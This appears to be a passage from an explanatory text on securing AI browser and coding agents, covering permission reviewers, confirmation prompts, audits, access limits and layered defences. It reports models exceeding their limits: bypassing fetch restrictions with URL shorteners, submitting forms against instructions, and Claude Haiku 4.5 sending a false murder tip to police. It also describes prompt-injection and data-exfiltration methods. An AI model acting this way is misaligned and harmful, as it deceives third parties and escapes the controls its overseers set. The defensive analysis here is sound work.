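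Classifiers are weakest when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. They judged each action by fixed rules about which items the user had authorised the agent to change. An earlier version of Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions.

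Part of the problem was that auto mode exempted most edits to files in the user's project from review. When the usual command for cancelling a job was unavailable, the agent sometimes cancelled it by editing the file that listed the jobs. A browser agent could have a similar gap if its software reviewed form submissions but not link clicks. But even among the actions it checked, auto mode's reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

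Ji and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult, so these figures are compatible with the much lower error rates Anthropic measured on its employees' work. The figures show how much a reviewer's performance depends on the request. In many of these tasks, the user's messages didn't make clear which items the agent could change, so asking the user a short question before acting would have helped more than a stricter classifier.

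## Which harms can wait for later review?

Confirmation prompts and automated reviewers both miss some bad actions, so it matters which harms an auditor can still repair. That depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how soon the harm is complete. If an agent puts the wrong printer in a shopping cart, the user can remove it a week later and lose nothing, but if the agent gives a stranger the user's card number, a review one minute later may come too late.

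### From a draft to a disclosed password

An unsent email or a full shopping cart normally has no outside effect until someone sends the email or pays. Asking the user about every draft would waste attention that is better spent on the final step. Review of a refundable order can also wait, but only until the return period ends.

Some actions keep causing harm until someone stops them. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks an agent to read an update about billing exports and summarise the next steps. A planted note on the page tells the agent to clear an "access review" first by choosing the default positive option on another service's consent page. An agent that obeys gives outside software access to the account, and this access can outlast the session. An auditor who discovers this access a month later can withdraw the permission but can't recover data the software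 has already copied.

Most of the damage from a stolen password happens when someone uses it, which a program can do within seconds. The user can change the password to prevent further use, but can't change a medical diagnosis that has been leaked.

| Action | When the harm is complete | What a confirmation prompt can do | What an action reviewer can do | What a later audit can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
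| Draft or full cart | Not before someone sends or pays | Little, so it should wait for the final step | Little, for the same reason | Correct it, if nobody has sent or paid yet |
| Refundable order | When the return period ends | Stop a wrong item, price or address | Stop an order that doesn't fit the request | Recover most of the money, if it is in time |
| Permission for other software | It grows until someone withdraws the permission | Stop it, if the user understands the request | Stop access that the task doesn't need | End the access, but not recover copied data |
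| Sent message | When the recipient reads it or acts on it | Stop a wrong recipient or text | Stop a message nobody asked for | Send a correction |
| Disclosed password | When someone uses it | Stop it, if the prompt shows the destination | Block the transfer | Change the password and look for misuse |
| Disclosed private fact | Almost at once | Stop it, if the prompt shows the data | Block the transfer | Warn the user |

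A password is safest when the agent can't access it. According to Parker, the model in Chrome has no direct access to stored passwords, and the browser asks the user before its password manager signs in to a site. In its automated security tests, Google also prioritizes attacks that could do lasting harm, such as those involving payments or stolen login details.

Even reversible harm often goes unrepaired if a sampling audit is the only way to find it. Suppose agents place 1,000 wrong orders of €200 each, and customers have 30 days to return them. The operator audits 1% of sessions within a week, and its auditors notice 80% of the errors they see. They would find about eight of the orders in time to return them, recovering €1,600 out of €200,000. They could recover more if the errors had a common cause that they could search for in other sessions.

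Most of the recovery would come from customers who opened the parcel and found the wrong printer. The guest in the hotel example gets the right room, so nothing prompts them to check. Later review is therefore a reasonable main safeguard only if someone can undo the action and is likely to notice the problem in time.

### Opening a page can disclose data

A browser sends a page's address to the website before the page loads. If the address contains the user's phone number, the site's owner has the number even if the agent never reads the page. Some pages also send text to the site as the visitor types it, and on those pages an approval prompt just before the agent presses "submit" would come too late.

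Users wouldn't tolerate a prompt for every link, and an audit can't recover data once it has been sent, so software has to check addresses before the agent opens them. Willison (2026) describes one such check in Anthropic's Claude chat, where the page-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. This stopped attackers from getting Claude to leak private information by adding it to the end of an address and opening that address.

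But the tool could also follow links embedded in web pages, a loophole that Ayush Paul discovered. An attacker's page could, for example, offer one link for each letter of the alphabet, and the agent could spell out the user's name by following them in order. A six-letter surname would take six page loads, and every address would already exist on the attacker's site.

Models have also bypassed such limits when no attacker was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude used URL shorteners to avoid restrictions in its fetch tool.

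### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The same report, published on October 9, describes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the police without any hidden instructions prompting it. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The site contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

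An Anthropic AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on July 18. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives October 8 as the date it told them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

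The police site had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Officials did not explain why the site marked it as spam, so it is hard to know whether it would do the same with the next false tip. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, an audit in late September could have led to an apology, but it would have come too late to prevent the investigation.

Anthropic's instructions, as quoted by ABC News, prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. An action reviewer that compared the tip with these instructions might have made the same mistake as the agent, because Claude had been asked to invent a task and perform it. A fixed rule that blocked every form on a live site would have stopped the tip, but it would also have blocked many harmless tasks.

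Instructions alone are also weak protection. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before it submitted them. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the tip, but the delay would have been just as long if the form had mattered more. Other discoveries have taken longer. One break-in that Anthropic found in its search of old test runs dated from January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found the records while preparing transcripts for METR,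 an organisation that evaluates AI models.

After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Bot Mutiny reports that it also took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with strong containment. Anthropic built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, which is a minimum, since the next case may look different. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

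Anthropic had already deployed a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. In its account of those earlier security efforts, Anthropic says the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier was probably of little use against the false tip, because that test was supposed to take place on real websites. Most of these measures either check actions before they take effect or remove the agent's access. But an evaluation without the live web can't fully show how an agent behaves there.

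### Giving the agent less access

Removing access is also an option for agents in ordinary use. An agent that can't open the user's email can't leak it, however persuasive a planted instruction is, so nobody has to review the attempt.

Logged-out browsing is the simplest way to limit what an agent can do. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user in later requests. An agent that uses the same browser sends the same cookies, so the site treats its clicks as the user's. Without those cookies, the agent is an anonymous visitor that can compare hotels but can't read the user's messages or change an account. OpenAI recommends logged-out mode in Atlas whenever a task doesn't require the user's accounts. For tasks that do, the user can limit the agent to particular signed-in sites.

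Logged-out mode makes an agent less useful only for some tasks. A logged-out agent can't answer an email or reorder last month's groceries, but it can do nearly all the research for a holiday. OpenAI gives no figure for the share of tasks that need a login. Logged-out mode also can't protect information that the user includes in the request.

Chrome's design limits which sites the agent can use in each task. Browsers already have a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin (roughly, one website) from reading pages on another. An agent can bypass this policy by reading a private page on one site and typing its contents into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how agentic browsers choose actions using a history of what the agent has observed, which can carry text between sites. The paper proposes checks that use labels for the origins involved.

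Parker describes a different approach, which uses two lists of sites for each task. The agent can read sites on the read-only list, but can click and type only on sites on the read-writable list. For a grocery order, a recipe site could be on the read-only list and the user's supermarket on the read-writable one. If part of a page, such as an advertisement in an embedded frame, comes from an unlisted origin, Chrome doesn't show that part to the model. The agent can propose new sites, but they must pass a separate check.

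These lists limit where an attacker can reach the agent and where stolen data can go. They don't help if the attacker has posted a review on the supermarket's own site, or can read what the agent writes there. A strict check will also sometimes exclude a site the agent needs. Google launched a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list, and said it would tune the checks to reduce "unnecessary friction". Parker doesn't report how many tasks the limits interrupt.

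*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chrome extension that sandboxes browser agents and offers finer control, and it reports some measurements. A user or company may want a rule such as "spend no more than $50 on Amazon", but a browser agent acts through clicks, and what a click does depends on the page.

Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. In a real attack on OpenAI's Operator, the attacker planted a comment on the programming site GitHub with instructions to fetch the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, and send it to the attacker. The researchers tried to prevent this kind of attack on another agent by blocking direct visits to Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site and clicked on the result.

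CELLMATE therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, which have clearer meanings than clicks:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's requests and what each one does, such as placing an order or adding a login key.
2. The developers or another trusted party provide rules for these requests, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model selects the rules that fit the user's task and fills in details such as the price.
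4. The extension intercepts every request from the agent's browser and blocks those that break the rules, however the agent triggered them.

CELLMATE blocked the attacks in WASP, a prompt injection benchmark for web agents, while adding 7.25% to 15% to response times. If the same delay applied to a whole ten-minute task, it would add 44 to 90 seconds. The best models chose and filled in the rules with an overall accuracy above 94%. That is good for a prototype, but an error can block the task or leave the agent with too much access, so even a few errors per 100 tasks would matter to a large service.

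CELLMATE also depends on sites publishing accurate sitemaps. Meng and colleagues argue that developers already maintain similar files for search engines and browser security, and want to protect their users. Small shops may still not publish sitemaps, though limits would often be most useful on their sites. CELLMATE also doesn't track where data came from. If the rules let an agent comment on GitHub, a hidden instruction could make it post private information in a permitted comment.

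### A combined design for a 50-page purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a printer for under €200, and the agent reads 50 pages on nine sites before ordering from a shop where the user has an account. A sensible design would combine limited access, automatic review, one confirmation and a chance of a later audit.

The agent is logged in only at the shop, which is also the only site where it can fill in forms. A fixed rule in the shop's part of the browser stops it from spending more than €200. The software checks each new address before opening it, and an action reviewer compares every action with the user's request.

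When the cart is ready, the user gets a single prompt. It shows the printer's model, the seller, the total, the delivery address, any recurring charge and the last day for returns. The software copies these details from the shop's checkout page.

Afterwards, the operator keeps the full record and may select it for an audit. The operator could audit 1% of ordinary purchases and 20% of those where the reviewer refused an action or the seller was new to the user. Auditors should finish while the user can still return the printer.

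| Layer | An attack it can stop | What it leaves to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | A planted review tells the agent to enter the card details on an unfamiliar site | Attacks that use the permitted shop |
| Automatic review | A product page tells the agent to add a monthly ink subscription | Harmful actions that appear to fit the request |
| Confirmation | The agent chooses an unknown seller or the wrong model | Details the user overlooks, and reasons the prompt can't show |
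| Later audit | A fake review has made the agent prefer a poor printer | Sessions nobody selects, and harm nobody can undo |

The fake review is the hardest of these attacks to stop because the purchase itself looks correct, as when an agent books a hotel that a planted review praised. An auditor who compared several sources could notice the fake, and the operator could then look for other purchases that followed the same review.

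This arrangement takes perhaps half a minute of the user's attention instead of several hours of reading, but it makes the agent less flexible. If an unfamiliar shop sells the same printer for €30 less, the agent must ask before ordering there, and the user has to decide whether the saving is worth the extra risk.

### Why the failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the access limits fail to stop 20% of attacks, the action reviewer misses 10%, and the user approves 40% of the bad actions they are shown. Multiplying these rates gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4, so only 0.8% of attacks would get through all three. This is correct only if an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The general formula is

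P(all miss) = P(limits miss) × P(reviewer misses | limits miss) × P(user misses | both miss),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The later rates can be much higher than the averages, because the attacks that remain are the difficult ones. In this invented example, 10% of attacks look plausible to every layer:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Limits miss | Reviewer misses | User misses | All three miss |
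|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 90% | 12% | 2% | 34% | 0.08% |
| Plausible | 10% | 92% | 82% | 94% | 70.9% |
| All attacks | 100% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 7.2% |

The average miss rates are the same as before, but nine times as many attacks succeed. Nearly all the successful attacks are plausible ones, so another layer that is good at catching obvious attacks would hardly help.

In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, the testers and auto mode missed the same commands slightly more often than chance would predict. If their misses had been unrelated, about 100 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The difference was bound to be small, because the testers missed most of the commands and auto mode allowed only 116 in total.

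Layers can share a weakness because of their design. Chrome, for example, uses versions of its User Alignment Critic to check both new sites and proposed actions. A false reason that gets past one check may also get past the other, even though neither reads the web page directly. If the agent also writes the explanation in the confirmation prompt, the user may approve for the same false reason. A vague request weakens every layer that relies on it, just as the gap in Anthropic's instructions could have misled both Claude and a reviewer in the Philadelphia case.

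Developers can reduce this overlap by using checks that fail for different reasons, such as a model that judges intentions and ordinary code that enforces a price limit. They also need to test all the layers on the same attacks and count how many get through the whole system. The €200 limit is useful even when the other layers fail together, because an attacker who gets past them still can't spend more than that.
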